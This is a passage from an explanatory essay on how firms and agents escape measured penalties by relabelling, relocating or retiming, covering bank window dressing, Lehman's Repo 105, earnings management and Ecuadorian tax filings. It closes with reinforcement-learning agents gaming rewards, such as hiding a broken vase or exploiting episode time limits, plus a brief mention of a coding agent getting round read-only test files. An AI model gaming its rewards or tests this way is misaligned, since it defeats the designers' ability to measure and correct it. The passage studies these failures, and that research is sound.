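Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them. He estimates that this mispricing costs the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of revenue. To find out whether retiming is harmless, a company should therefore compare the terms of the deals that moved with those of similar deals that did not. A sales total covering both quarters would not show what the customer would have paid for the software without the rush to close.

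Decisions based on the figure can also cause harm. If a county stays below the particle limit only because its air is cleaner on monitored days, its factories avoid controls that would have applied all year. The harm is then the difference between the county's air and the air it would have had under those controls, which could be much more than 1.6 per cent.

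## Banks that shrink their balance sheets on reporting dates

Regulators often measure a bank's risk from what it holds on the last day of a quarter or year. A bank can hold less on that day and return to its usual size soon afterwards, which is a form of window dressing. The best evidence comes from the extra capital that the world's largest banks must hold, because the reward for shrinking is large and researchers can estimate which banks have the most to gain.

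### Repos and derivatives

A repo, or repurchase agreement, is a loan in the form of a sale. A bank that needs cash sells a bond and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. If it receives €100 million and pays back €100,011,000 a day later, it has borrowed at an annual rate of about 4 per cent. The lender keeps the bond if the bank fails to pay.

Large banks borrow from some clients in the repo market and lend to others, and both can make their balance sheets bigger. If a bank lets its overnight repos lapse on 30 December and starts new ones on 2 January, they do not appear in its year-end figures. Unlike Lehman's Repo 105 deals, this does not require the bank to describe the loans differently.

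Banks also shrink their over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, which are privately negotiated contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. In a typical interest rate swap, one party might pay a fixed 3 per cent a year on €100 million while the other pays the market rate. If the market rate is 3.2 per cent, the second party owes the first a net €200,000 for the year. The €100 million, called the notional amount, never changes hands, so notional amounts are far larger than the sums at risk. A bank can reduce its total notional amount by letting short contracts expire and delaying new ones.

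### How a year-end score sets a bank's capital

A global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, is one whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The Basel Committee, through which central banks and supervisors agree international standards, scores large banks on 13 indicators of their importance. These fall into five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. Leaving aside some adjustments, the score is

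S = 10,000 × Σ w × (x ÷ X)

where x is the bank's amount of an indicator, X is the total for all the banks in the sample, and w is the indicator's weight. OTC derivatives have a weight of about 6.67 per cent and recently had a total notional amount of about €611 trillion. A bank with €30 trillion of them therefore gets about 33 points from that indicator.

The Basel Committee calculates the scores from data for the previous fiscal year-end and sorts the banks into buckets. The bucket determines the surcharge, which is extra capital that the bank must hold as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets (its assets, with riskier ones counting for more). The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the American rules, describes the current scale:

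| Score | Surcharge |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The global systemic bank list for 2026 contains 29 banks. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that only two changed buckets. BNP Paribas's surcharge rose from 1.5 to 2 per cent, and the Japanese bank MUFG's fell from 1.5 to 1 per cent. A bank's score also changes when its business really grows or shrinks, so neither move is evidence of window dressing. The new surcharges apply from January 2028, so a bank's position at a single year-end can affect its capital requirement about two years later.

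### Why a few days' contraction pays

Suppose a bank has €600 billion of risk-weighted assets and would score 233 if it carried on as usual in December. Its surcharge would be 1.5 per cent, or €9 billion. If it lowers its score to 229, the surcharge falls to €6 billion. Capital from shareholders costs more than borrowed money. If the difference is 6 percentage points a year, needing €3 billion less capital saves the bank €180 million a year.

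To lose the four points, the bank has to give up some business. Suppose that business earns €1 billion a year, spread evenly over 250 business days, and the bank has to give it up for five days around each measurement. The table shows the cost under three ways of measuring the score.

| Score based on | Business days given up | Earnings lost | Cost of capital saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end snapshot | 5 | €20 million | €180 million |
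| Average of four quarter-ends | 20 | €80 million | €180 million |
| Average of every business day | 250 | €1 billion | €180 million |

The bank gains from shrinking under the first two rules but not under the third. The example leaves out trading costs and the annoyance of clients the bank turns away, which could make shrinking four times a year unattractive.

Most of the gain comes from the step at 230. A bank that would score 280 saves nothing by losing four points, just as a carmaker gains nothing by trimming a vehicle that is far above a weight limit. Banks cannot hit an exact score, because it depends on exchange rates and on what every other bank does, so those close to a step have a reason to leave a margin.

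A bank that shrinks its balance sheet on reporting dates is escaping by retiming. The regulator wants to know how much damage the bank's failure would do at any time of year, but the bank is its usual size for most of the year.

When a bank shrinks its balance sheet on the reporting date, it can raise other banks' scores, because each score is based on shares of a total. If two banks each hold 100 units out of 1,000 and one cuts its holding to 80, the total falls to 980 and the other bank's share rises from 10 to 10.2 per cent. A bank could therefore face a higher surcharge only because its competitors shrank.

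### Evidence that the rules cause contractions

Banks might shrink in December for reasons unrelated to their scores. Clients often reduce their risks before the new year, and trading is generally quieter. Naylor, Corrias and Welz tried to separate these causes in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, a 2024 Basel Committee working paper. They used quarterly data from 2010 to 2022, which covered several years before and after the surcharges began to take effect in 2016. The sample was 70 of the largest banks, which accounted for 97 per cent of the world's OTC derivatives by notional amount.

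The measure of window dressing was the gap between a bank's year-end figure and the average of the quarter-ends before and after it. If a bank has €20 trillion of derivatives in September, €17 trillion in December and €20 trillion in March, the gap is €3 trillion.

They then compared banks that expected to be just below a step with banks above a step or far from one. Since a bank cannot know its next score, they estimated its expected position from its previous score, adjusted for exchange rates and its growth relative to the market. This is the difference-in-differences method that Duchin and colleagues used to study polluting plants. A general December slowdown would cancel out if it affected both groups equally.

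Before 2016, banks just below a step behaved similarly to the others. Afterwards, they cut their year-end derivatives significantly more. The result held when the researchers controlled for each bank's size, business model, capital and home country. Year-end OTC derivatives contracted by just under €70 trillion in total, and the researchers attribute about €30 trillion of this to the G-SIB rules. That €30 trillion is between 3 and 5 per cent of global activity.

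Some banks also face a surcharge for their importance to their home country, and only the higher of the two surcharges applies. Banks whose domestic surcharge is higher gain nothing from a slightly lower global score. These banks did less window dressing on average, which further supports this explanation.

The €30 trillion figure is less certain than the finding that the rules have an effect. The comparison group includes banks above a step, some of which could gain by dropping below it. When two banks end a derivative between them, it disappears from both sets of books, so a contraction at one bank can spread to a bank in the comparison group. Both problems would make the estimate too low. But if clients turned away by the other banks took their business to the comparison banks, the comparison banks would shrink less than they otherwise would have, and the estimate would be too high.

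The results for repos are weaker. Year-end repo activity fell by hundreds of billions of euros, and banks below a step tended to cut more, but Naylor and colleagues are cautious about the cause because the results depended on how they accounted for each bank's type of business. A bank that mostly trades in financial markets can shrink its repos more easily than one that mostly serves households.

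Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, examined a broader set of exposures. They found that G-SIBs cut the year-end exposures that determine their surcharges by roughly twice as much as other banks, and reversed the cuts early the next year. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because G-SIBs might differ from smaller banks in ways that make them less active in December. The pattern was strongest at G-SIBs near a step or with high surcharges, which is more convincing. The reversal also makes it unlikely that these banks had decided to shrink permanently.

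The contractions may do harm beyond distorting the scores. Naylor and colleagues warn that they make markets more volatile, limit clients' access to them, and could amplify a shock at the end of the year. They cite research on repo markets by Bassi and colleagues, among others. A pension fund that relies on overnight loans, for example, could struggle to get the cash it needs on 31 December if its usual bank is reluctant to lend that day.

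### The industry's reply

In their *Consultation response* (2024), GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three trade associations for banks and other financial firms, call the working paper's results inconclusive. They point out that the repo results miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. This criticism is fair, and the researchers were themselves cautious about those results. The associations accept that the derivatives results are statistically significant but object that the model explains too little of the variation in the data.

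This second objection is weaker. A medical trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure even if diet, age and exercise explain most of the differences between patients. A missing factor would undermine the derivatives result only if it changed around 2016 and affected banks just below a step differently from the rest, and the associations do not identify such a factor.

The associations suggest other reasons for the year-end fall. Governments issue fewer bonds in December, and investors reduce their exposure as trading thins out. These probably explain part of the contraction, and Naylor and colleagues attribute more than half of it to causes other than the G-SIB rules. The associations also mention that banks charge more for repos over the year-end because of balance-sheet costs, which reduces client demand. But raising prices is one way for a bank to shrink, so if the higher price reflects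 the cost of a higher surcharge, the drop in demand is part of the window dressing.

Another possible cause is compression, in which banks cancel contracts that offset each other. If A owes B, B owes C and C owes A the same payments on €10 billion of notional, cancelling all three contracts removes €30 billion of notional without changing anyone's risk. The associations are right that this real simplification should not be mistaken for window dressing. But they also say that compression happens regularly and does not target only the year-end, so it poorly explains a dip in December, especially at banks close to a step.

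The associations' most specific argument is that scores are too hard to change. They calculate that a bank would have to cut its total exposures by €51 billion to lower its score by one point, which they consider unrealistic. But their own figures show that cutting trading and available-for-sale securities by about €5 billion would have the same effect, and a large bank can sell these much more easily. The calculation also treats each indicator separately. OTC derivatives are one indicator and contribute to five others, so cutting them can lower several parts of the score. The associations themselves complain that the framework counts derivatives repeatedly.

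Their argument about cost is stronger. Banks currently prepare their G-SIB figures through quarterly processes that include checks on the data. A group with subsidiaries in many countries would have to redesign these processes to produce daily or monthly averages, and the figures could be less reliable if staff had less time to check them. Daily measurement would probably add little for some indicators, such as Level 3 assets, which have no readily observable market price and are hard to sell and buy back within a few days.

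The objection is less persuasive for the items that banks can change most easily. The Federal Reserve notes that American G-SIBs already have to report or keep daily data on OTC derivatives and on trading and available-for-sale securities. Its rules also average one measure, reliance on short-term funding from financial markets, over every business day of the year. Daily averaging is therefore feasible for at least some indicators at the largest American banks, though smaller banks might find it harder.

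As a compromise, the associations propose averaging the four quarter-end figures, which banks can already supply. They argue that quarterly data good enough to detect window dressing should be good enough to prevent it. But the September and March figures were useful for comparison because they did not count towards most banks' G-SIB scores. If they did count, banks would have a reason to shrink on those dates too, and researchers would lose their comparison.

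### The move towards averages

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed calculating banks' scores from averages over the year. It asked whether banks should average daily, month-end or quarter-end figures, and according to Retail Banker International's *big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*, it preferred daily ones. The proposed rules would have applied in full from January 2027. The associations asked for a later date because banks were already changing their systems for other new capital rules.

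*Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, notes that averaging might calm repo markets at year-end but reduce how much business banks can take on. A bank that now shrinks for five days would have to hold more capital or stay smaller all year. If its low year-end score was misleading, that is roughly what the surcharge was meant to achieve, but clients may still find it harder or more expensive to borrow.

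On 16 October 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to address window dressing. It also began a consultation on the wider scoring method. Basel standards do not bind any bank until national authorities put them into their own rules.

An American G-SIB calculates one score by the Basel method and another by a US method that gives weight to short-term funding and uses fixed coefficients in place of worldwide totals. The higher of the two resulting surcharges applies. Because the coefficients are fixed, the second score depends only on the bank's own figures. The Federal Reserve chose fixed coefficients partly so that banks could predict how their actions would affect their surcharges, but this also makes it easier for a bank to work out how much it needs to shrink in December.

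The Federal Reserve (2023) proposed replacing some single-date figures with daily or monthly averages but has since withdrawn that proposal. Under its new proposal, from March 2026, banks would report daily averages for OTC derivatives, trading and available-for-sale securities, and most of their claims on and debts to other financial firms. Some other items would use monthly figures. In SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, a joint letter on the new proposal, trade associations ask for monthly figures for derivatives as well. Twelve measurement dates would be harder to prepare for than one, but a bank would still know all of them in advance.

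The Federal Reserve also wants narrower steps in its second method. Suppose each step were 20 points wide and worth 0.1 percentage points, instead of 100 points and 0.5. The bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets would need €600 million less capital after dropping a step, instead of €3 billion. But more banks would be within a few points of a step, so the incentive would spread to more banks rather than disappear. Averaging would do more to stop brief contractions.

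The American changes were close to completion but not final at the start of December 2026. *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish the surcharge framework shortly, without giving a date. The next day, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported that six American banks faced higher surcharges under the domestic rules than under Basel's, and that the planned reforms could narrow the difference. A smaller surcharge would reduce banks' incentive to window-dress only if it also reduced what they gain by crossing a step.

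## Combining the escapes and switching between them

In the year before its bankruptcy in September 2008, the American investment bank Lehman Brothers used deals it called Repo 105 to take tens of billions of dollars of securities off its balance sheet at the end of each quarter. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, reconstructs these deals from the bank's emails, accounting manuals and interviews with its staff. The deals combined a new label, a particular legal entity and careful timing. Many escapes need only one of these methods, but someone who can no longer use one can often switch to another.

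### How Repo 105 worked

From mid-2007, investors pressed investment banks to reduce their leverage, roughly the value of a bank's assets for each dollar of its owners' money. Lehman published a "net leverage" ratio that left out some assets, such as securities it held as collateral for loans to others.

Valukas gives a simplified example. A bank with $450 billion of net assets and $27 billion of equity has a net leverage ratio of 16.7. It raises $50 billion through an ordinary repo of bonds and uses the cash to repay other debts. An ordinary repo counts as a loan, so the bonds stay on the balance sheet and the ratio is still 16.7. If the bank instead books the repo as a sale, the bonds leave the balance sheet and net assets fall to $400 billion. The ratio drops to 14.8, although the bank still has to buy the bonds back a few days later.

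American accounting rules allowed a bank to book a repo as a sale only if it gave up control of the bonds. A bank kept control if it received enough cash to cover nearly all the cost of replacing them. In an ordinary repo of government bonds, Lehman handed over roughly $102 of bonds for every $100 it borrowed, so it kept control. In a Repo 105 deal it handed over at least $105 and reasoned that $100 was no longer enough. Lenders did not usually ask for the extra bonds. Lehman offered them so that it could book the deal as a sale, much as manufacturers shortened their arrows to avoid a tax.

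The deal also had to be a true sale in law, and Lehman could not find an American law firm that would say it was. The London firm Linklaters gave Lehman's London subsidiary that opinion under English law. When Lehman's American subsidiaries wanted to use Repo 105, they passed their bonds to the London subsidiary, which made the deal for them.

Most of the deals lasted seven to ten days. Lehman did more of them just before each reporting date, then bought the bonds back early in the new quarter.

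| Reporting date | Repo 105 deals outstanding | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| 29 February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| 31 May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

These effects were large. Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, noted in its working papers that a change of 0.1 in net leverage usually counted as material. Lehman also exceeded its own $25 billion limit on the deals by about $25 billion on both dates in 2008. Lehman was still reducing its leverage, but from a higher level than investors knew. The reported fall in net leverage between November and May was 4.0, and it would have been 3.9 without Repo 105.

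Lehman could have borrowed more cheaply through ordinary repos, using the same bonds and mostly the same lenders, so a need for cash does not explain the deals. Martin Kelly, its global financial controller, told Valukas that the only motive was to shrink the balance sheet, and that he had warned two successive chief financial officers of the risk to Lehman's reputation.

### Which part of Repo 105 was necessary

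The test questions distinguish the three parts of Lehman's deals. If Lehman had booked the deals as loans, the whole $50 billion would have stayed on its balance sheet, so the label was essential.

Lehman moved bonds to its London subsidiary because it could get the legal opinion there that it needed to use the label. This part of the scheme was not an escape by relocating, because Lehman included the subsidiary's figures in the group's accounts, so moving the bonds would have achieved nothing by itself.

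The deals had to be in force on the reporting date, but they did not have to be brief. Lehman would have reported the same ratio if it had kept $50 billion of them running all year. It even had an internal rule to keep the amount outstanding at about 80 per cent of the month-end figure, but it did not follow that rule. Short deals were cheaper because Repo 105 cost more than ordinary borrowing.

A rule that treated a sale of bonds as a loan whenever the seller had to buy the same bonds back would have stopped Repo 105 in any country. Requiring a legal opinion from the country where the bonds came from would have stopped the American subsidiaries from using it, but would not have stopped deals that used the London subsidiary's own bonds.

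Daily averaging would have made Repo 105 deals less useful to Lehman without preventing them. Suppose Lehman had $50 billion of them outstanding for ten days of a 91-day quarter and none on the other days. They would have reduced its average assets by about $5.5 billion and its net leverage in May 2008 by about 0.2 instead of 1.8. To get the full benefit, Lehman would have had to pay the extra cost of the deals all quarter.

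If Lehman had disclosed the deals, investors could have added the $50 billion back themselves. Instead, Lehman stated in its accounts that it treated repos as loans. Valukas did not decide whether booking the deals as sales complied with the accounting rule, but he found enough evidence to support legal claims that failing to disclose them had made Lehman's accounts misleading. Repo 105 may therefore have combined an escape with false reporting, because the ratio could have been correct under the rule even though Lehman wrongly described how it treated repos.

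The label depended on the legal opinion, so a regulator could have blocked the American subsidiaries' deals by challenging either the label or the opinion. But Lehman had other ways to shrink its balance sheet. In February 2008, one manager asked a colleague to remove another $2 billion "either through Repo 105 or outright sales". If regulators had banned Repo 105, the manager could have asked for more sales.

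### A model of switching

Suppose a firm has 100 units of an activity and must pay 10 for each unit a regulator counts. It can avoid the charge on a unit by relabelling it (which costs 2), relocating it (4), retiming it (5) or eliminating it (8).

If every option is open, the firm relabels all 100 units for 200 instead of paying the 1,000 charge. The regulator tightens its definitions, so the firm relocates the units for 400. The regulator then extends the rule to other entities, and the firm retimes the units for 500. The regulator counts zero units each time, although all 100 still exist.

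The firm eliminates the activity, at a cost of 800, only when the regulator closes all three escapes. Closing just one or two, in any order, has no real effect except to make the firm spend more on escaping, because the cheapest remaining escape always costs less than 8.

Even closing all three escapes would not reduce the activity if a real reduction cost 12 per unit, because the firm would pay the charge instead. The regulator would at least have an accurate count of the activity.

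The model is too simple because it makes the hundredth unit as easy to relabel as the first. In practice, a firm will start with its most ambiguous waste or most easily delayed sale, so each further unit will be harder. Suppose the first unit costs about 2 to relabel, 4 to relocate or 5 to retime, and each further unit by the same escape costs 0.1 more. A real reduction still costs 8 per unit.

The firm now mixes its methods. It keeps using each escape until the next unit would cost more than it would by another route.

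| Escapes the regulator has closed | Units relabelled | Units relocated | Units retimed | Units really eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Relabelling | 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Relabelling and relocating | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Closing the first escape now produces some real change. Of the 50 units the firm can no longer relabel, it eliminates 30, relocates ten and retimes ten. Substitution is therefore partial, at 40 per cent, whereas with constant costs all the relabelled units moved to another escape.

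Which escape the regulator closes first also matters. If it had started with retiming, the firm would have relabelled 60 units, relocated 40 and eliminated none. A developer who makes test files read-only has a similar problem if a coding agent can switch to another method that is almost as easy.

### Managers with several ways to raise profit

Company managers can make profits look better in at least three ways. They can change accounting estimates, change how the business operates, or relabel ordinary expenses as special items, the practice McVay studied.

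Changing an accounting estimate usually moves profit from one year to another. If a manager assumes that fewer customers will fail to pay, this year's profit rises, but a later year's profit falls when the customers do not pay. Accountants call this accrual-based earnings management, and it is usually a form of retiming.

Changing operations to raise this year's profit has real effects on the business. A manager can cut research or advertising, offer discounts to attract sales before the year ends, or make more goods than the company can sell. Overproduction raises profit because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over all the units it makes, including those it hasn't sold. If a factory with $1 million of fixed costs makes and sells 10,000 units, the full $1 million counts against this year's profit. If it makes 12,500 units and still sells 10,000, each unit is assigned $80 of fixed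 costs, so only $800,000 counts this year. The other $200,000 is recorded as part of the value of the 2,500 unsold units.

This complicates the switching model, in which the regulator wanted a real response. A company that cancels useful research to meet a profit forecast makes a real change, but its shareholders would probably have preferred a generous accounting estimate. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2013) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of chief financial officers had cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to deliver earnings.

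Congress made accounting manipulation riskier in 2002 by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after a series of scandals. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) compared how much companies used each method before and after the Act in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*. Accrual-based management rose steadily from 1987 until 2002 and then fell significantly, while real earnings management declined before the Act and increased significantly after it. They conclude that firms switched from accrual-based to real earnings management.

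Their evidence fits that explanation, but a comparison of two periods cannot isolate the effect of one law. The scandals themselves may have made managers and auditors more careful. Managers' pay also mattered, since the earlier rise in accrual-based earnings management coincided with a rise in share-based pay. The opposite trends are evidence of substitution, but they don't show how much real manipulation replaced each dollar of accounting manipulation, or that the replacement was complete.

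In *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, Zang (2012) found that managers favour whichever method costs their company less. She also used the methods' timing, since a manager has to cut advertising before the year ends but can still adjust accounting estimates afterwards. Suppose a manager needs another $10 million of profit and expects to get $6 million of it from changes to operations. If those changes bring in only $4 million, the manager has to find $6 million from estimates instead of $4 million.

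Zang found that managers adjust their use of accruals according to how much real manipulation they achieved. This is stronger evidence of switching than two opposite trends, because it connects the two methods within the same company and year. Managers may also plan to use both. In *Earnings Management Constraints*, Abernathy, Beyer and Rapley (2014) point out that Zang found a positive relationship between the predicted amounts of the two methods, which suggests that some managers combine them and then use one to make up for a shortfall in the other.

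Abernathy and colleagues added relabelling to the comparison. They tested whether companies were more likely to relabel expenses when something made the other two methods difficult, using logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating how different factors affect the likelihood of an outcome. They considered ten possible constraints and report the expected relationship for five of them:

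- **Constraints on changing operations:** poor financial condition, a small market share, and a high proportion of shares in the hands of institutions such as pension funds.
- **Constraints on changing estimates:** a balance sheet that leaves little room for further adjustments, and analysts who forecast the company's cash flow as well as its profit. Cash-flow forecasts make it easier to notice profits that no cash supports.

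Companies also relabelled less when they used the other two methods more, as one would expect if the methods are substitutes. The pattern of constraints held among companies that had barely met a profit target, which face the greatest temptation to manipulate.

These results show which companies were more likely to relabel, but not how many dollars they moved from one method to another. The result for financial condition is also somewhat uncertain, because struggling companies tend to have unusual core earnings for reasons other than relabelling.

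In the switching model, the firm relabels first because relabelling is the cheapest method. Abernathy and colleagues describe it as one of the last options, because managers can still relabel after settling the operations and the estimates. Relabelling also cannot always replace the other methods, since a manager whose bonus depends on total profit gains nothing from it.

### Ecuadorian firms whose revenue was checked

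The clearest measurement of switching comes from Ecuador, where the tax authority began to check firms' revenue on a large scale but could not easily check their costs. Taxable profit is revenue minus costs, so a firm can hide profit by underreporting revenue or overreporting costs. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied this case in *Dodging the Taxman*.

The authority compared firms' tax returns with outside records, such as credit card sales and purchases reported by their customers. In 2011 and 2012 it sent almost 8,000 notices about returns for 2008 to 2010 to firms that had reported less revenue than these records showed. The firms could no longer change what they had sold or bought in those years, so any response was a change in reporting.

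Most firms did nothing. Only 19 per cent of firms in the first round amended their returns, and 11 and 16 per cent did in the next two. Some notices never arrived, but the authority also had little power to follow them up. By law, it could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered the notice in person. It had sent these by email to save money.

In the second and third rounds, the notices stated how much revenue the authority had found. More than a third of the firms that amended their returns matched this figure exactly. Firms that raised their reported revenue did so by an average of 93 cents for every dollar of the gap, compared with only 36 cents in the first round, when the notices gave no figure. This suggests that firms were admitting to what they thought the authority already knew.

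The firms then raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. The specimen notice in the study shows a firm that declared $190,500 of revenue when the authority had calculated $255,300. Ecuadorian firms had to give 15 per cent of their profits to employees and paid 25 per cent tax on the rest. If the firm declares the missing $64,800 and leaves its costs alone, it therefore owes about $13,770 more tax. If it also adds 96 cents of costs for each extra dollar of revenue, its profit rises by only $2,592 and it owes about $550 more tax.

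The effect on government revenue was similarly small. Carrillo and colleagues calculate that the firms that amended their returns would have paid about $23 million more if they had declared all the missing revenue and changed nothing else. The notices raised about $2 million.

Some of the added costs could have been genuine, since a firm that left a whole branch of its business off its return would have omitted both the sales and the expenses. Carrillo and colleagues found that 26 per cent of all returns reported lower costs than outside records showed, perhaps because firms that hide revenue also hide costs so that their profit margins look normal.

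However, several findings suggest that firms chose the costs to cancel out the revenue. If they had forgotten part of the business, its profit margin should have resembled the margin on the rest, but the two were almost uncorrelated. The most common increase was in "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to check. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the costs were probably fake. Inventing a cost is false reporting rather than an escape, but the incentive to switch is the same.

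Substitution was therefore nearly complete among the firms that raised their reported revenue. The model helps to explain why. Once a firm is amending its return, adding $60,000 to a vague category of costs takes little more effort than adding $6,000. The authority could not tell false costs from real ones without a full audit, so each further dollar was hardly any harder to switch. Company managers face sharper limits, because research budgets run out and an optimistic estimate this year reduces profit later.

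Because the years in question were over, the firms in the study also could not respond by doing less business or changing how they did it. They could only pay more tax, misreport in another way, or ignore the notice. Firms that expect the authority to check their revenue in future might also change their real activity.

Carrillo and colleagues cite Yang (2008), who found that enforcement against one method of avoiding customs duties in the Philippines led importers to switch to another. Switching can also increase activity elsewhere by more than it reduces activity in the measured category. When cash-constrained companies in California moved production to other states, their total emissions rose.

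Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a government in Ecuador's position might allow firms to deduct only costs it can easily verify. Firms could then no longer offset higher reported revenue with costs that are hard to verify, as they did after the revenue checks. But an honest firm that bought supplies from a trader who gave no receipts would pay tax on profit it had not made.

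## The three escapes in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent can escape a penalty without knowing that anyone is measuring its behaviour, whereas the managers and firms in the earlier cases usually knew which figure they were trying to change. Most work on this before 2025 used small agents in simulated worlds, and some of the best-known examples are thought experiments.

### How a reward function sets the three conditions

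To penalise a robot for breaking things, a designer has to write code that determines when something has broken. The code might use a classifier, a program that sorts camera images into "broken" and "not broken". The classifier's output sets L, the camera's field of view sets P, and the end of the episode sets T.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Walking around the vase takes longer and loses the robot 1 point. The penalty for a breakage is 5 points.

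| What the robot does | Condition that fails | Score | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks around the vase | None | 9 | Intact |
| Knocks it over in front of the camera | None | 5 | Broken |
| Cracks it but leaves it standing, so the classifier answers "not broken" | Label | 10 | Broken |
| Pushes it behind a sofa, where it falls over | Place | 10 | Broken |
| Leaves it rocking, so that it falls after the episode ends | Time | 10 | Broken |

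The robot can learn any of the last three without a concept of hiding. Early in training it moves partly at random, and in one attempt it happens to push the vase behind the sofa. That attempt scores 10 instead of the usual 9, so training reinforces it. The training algorithm receives information about the vase only through the score.

Many reward functions also discount later rewards. The agent's total is then

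G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward at the first step and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the vase falls 100 steps after the robot delivers the box, the penalty is worth only about 1.8 points at the time of delivery. If it falls more than 160 steps later, breaking it pays better than walking around it, even if the episode never ends. Discounting therefore lets T take values between 0 and 1, and delay pays for the same reason that it pays to postpone a tax.

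### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when agents train on a reward that differs from what the designer wants. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and then scored the agents on the true reward. They sorted the flaws into three classes:

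- **Misweighting:** the proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, it might penalise sharp acceleration too lightly.
- **Ontological:** the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed in place of average commuting time.
- **Scope:** the proxy measures something over a restricted domain, such as part of the space or time that matters.

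The table shows how many proxies in each class led to a lower true reward, mainly as the researchers made the agents' neural networks larger.

| Class | Proxies tested | Proxies that lowered the true reward | Faulty part of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | v |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | v |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | P |

These counts depend partly on how the researchers made the agents more capable. One misweighted Atari proxy appears harmless in the table, but the true reward fell when they trained the agent for longer.

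The study's best-known result comes from a simulated motorway where cars join from a side road. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a self-driving car into the traffic, while larger ones learned to stop it on the side road so that the other cars did not have to slow down. This raised the average speed, although the stopped car never finished its commute. For example, if 20 cars average 20 metres per second when the car merges, and the other 19 average 22 when it stops, the average across all 20 rises to 20.9.

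This is specification gaming but not an escape, because the stopped car still counts towards the average, at a speed of zero. The designer chose the wrong v, as in the Lego task.

The one scope error is more like the escapes. Its proxy measured speed only near the merge, and the true reward fell suddenly once the agent's neural network passed a certain size. A plausible explanation is that the agent moved delays to a stretch of road that the proxy ignored, but the fall in true reward does not establish this. Pan and colleagues also give the example of a city that monitors speed only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. That would be a clear case of relocating, but they did not test it.

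Scope errors therefore correspond to relocating and retiming, but relabelling has no class of its own. If a classifier fails to recognise a cracked vase as broken, the error could be called ontological, because the code defines breakage wrongly, or a scope error, because it covers only some breakages. The two systems also describe different stages. Pan and colleagues classify the gap between the reward and the goal, which exists before training starts, while an escape occurs when an agent exploits that gap.

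Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, even in agents that had learned to exploit them. A designer who checked only the correlation would have missed the problem. Four of the five failures also appeared suddenly as networks grew, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. For the scope error, their best detectors ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On at least one of the five tasks, every detector they report in detail did only slightly better than guessing, or worse than guessing.

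### Penalties that arrive after the episode

Harm that comes after an episode ends doesn't reduce the agent's reward. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2017) illustrates this with the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay and get no reward or jump to state B and get 1 point. It can never leave B, and it loses 1 point for every step it spends there.

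In a ten-step episode, an agent that jumps on the first step scores 1 − 9 = −8. One that jumps on the last step scores 1, because the episode ends before the first penalty. This is retiming if the designer cares about what happens after the episode ends. If the task itself ends after ten steps, the agent has found the best solution.

The agent can do this only if it can tell how much time is left. Otherwise, its best option is to stay in A.

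Pardo and colleagues observed something similar when training an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. They used episodes of 300 steps and gave the agent a clock. It learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out. If it had fallen earlier, it would have lost the reward for the remaining steps.

If the time limit is only a convenience for training, Pardo and colleagues recommend partial-episode bootstrapping, which adds an estimate of future reward when an episode reaches the limit. In the Last Moment problem with γ = 0.9, being stuck in B forever is worth −10. An agent that jumps on the last step would now score 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, so it should stay in A. With this method, a Hopper agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

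However, the estimate has to be accurate. An agent that has rarely been in B with time left in the episode may not have learned how bad B is. Pardo and colleagues suggest starting episodes from varied states, so that the agent experiences situations it would otherwise reach only at the end.

### Side effects that happen later

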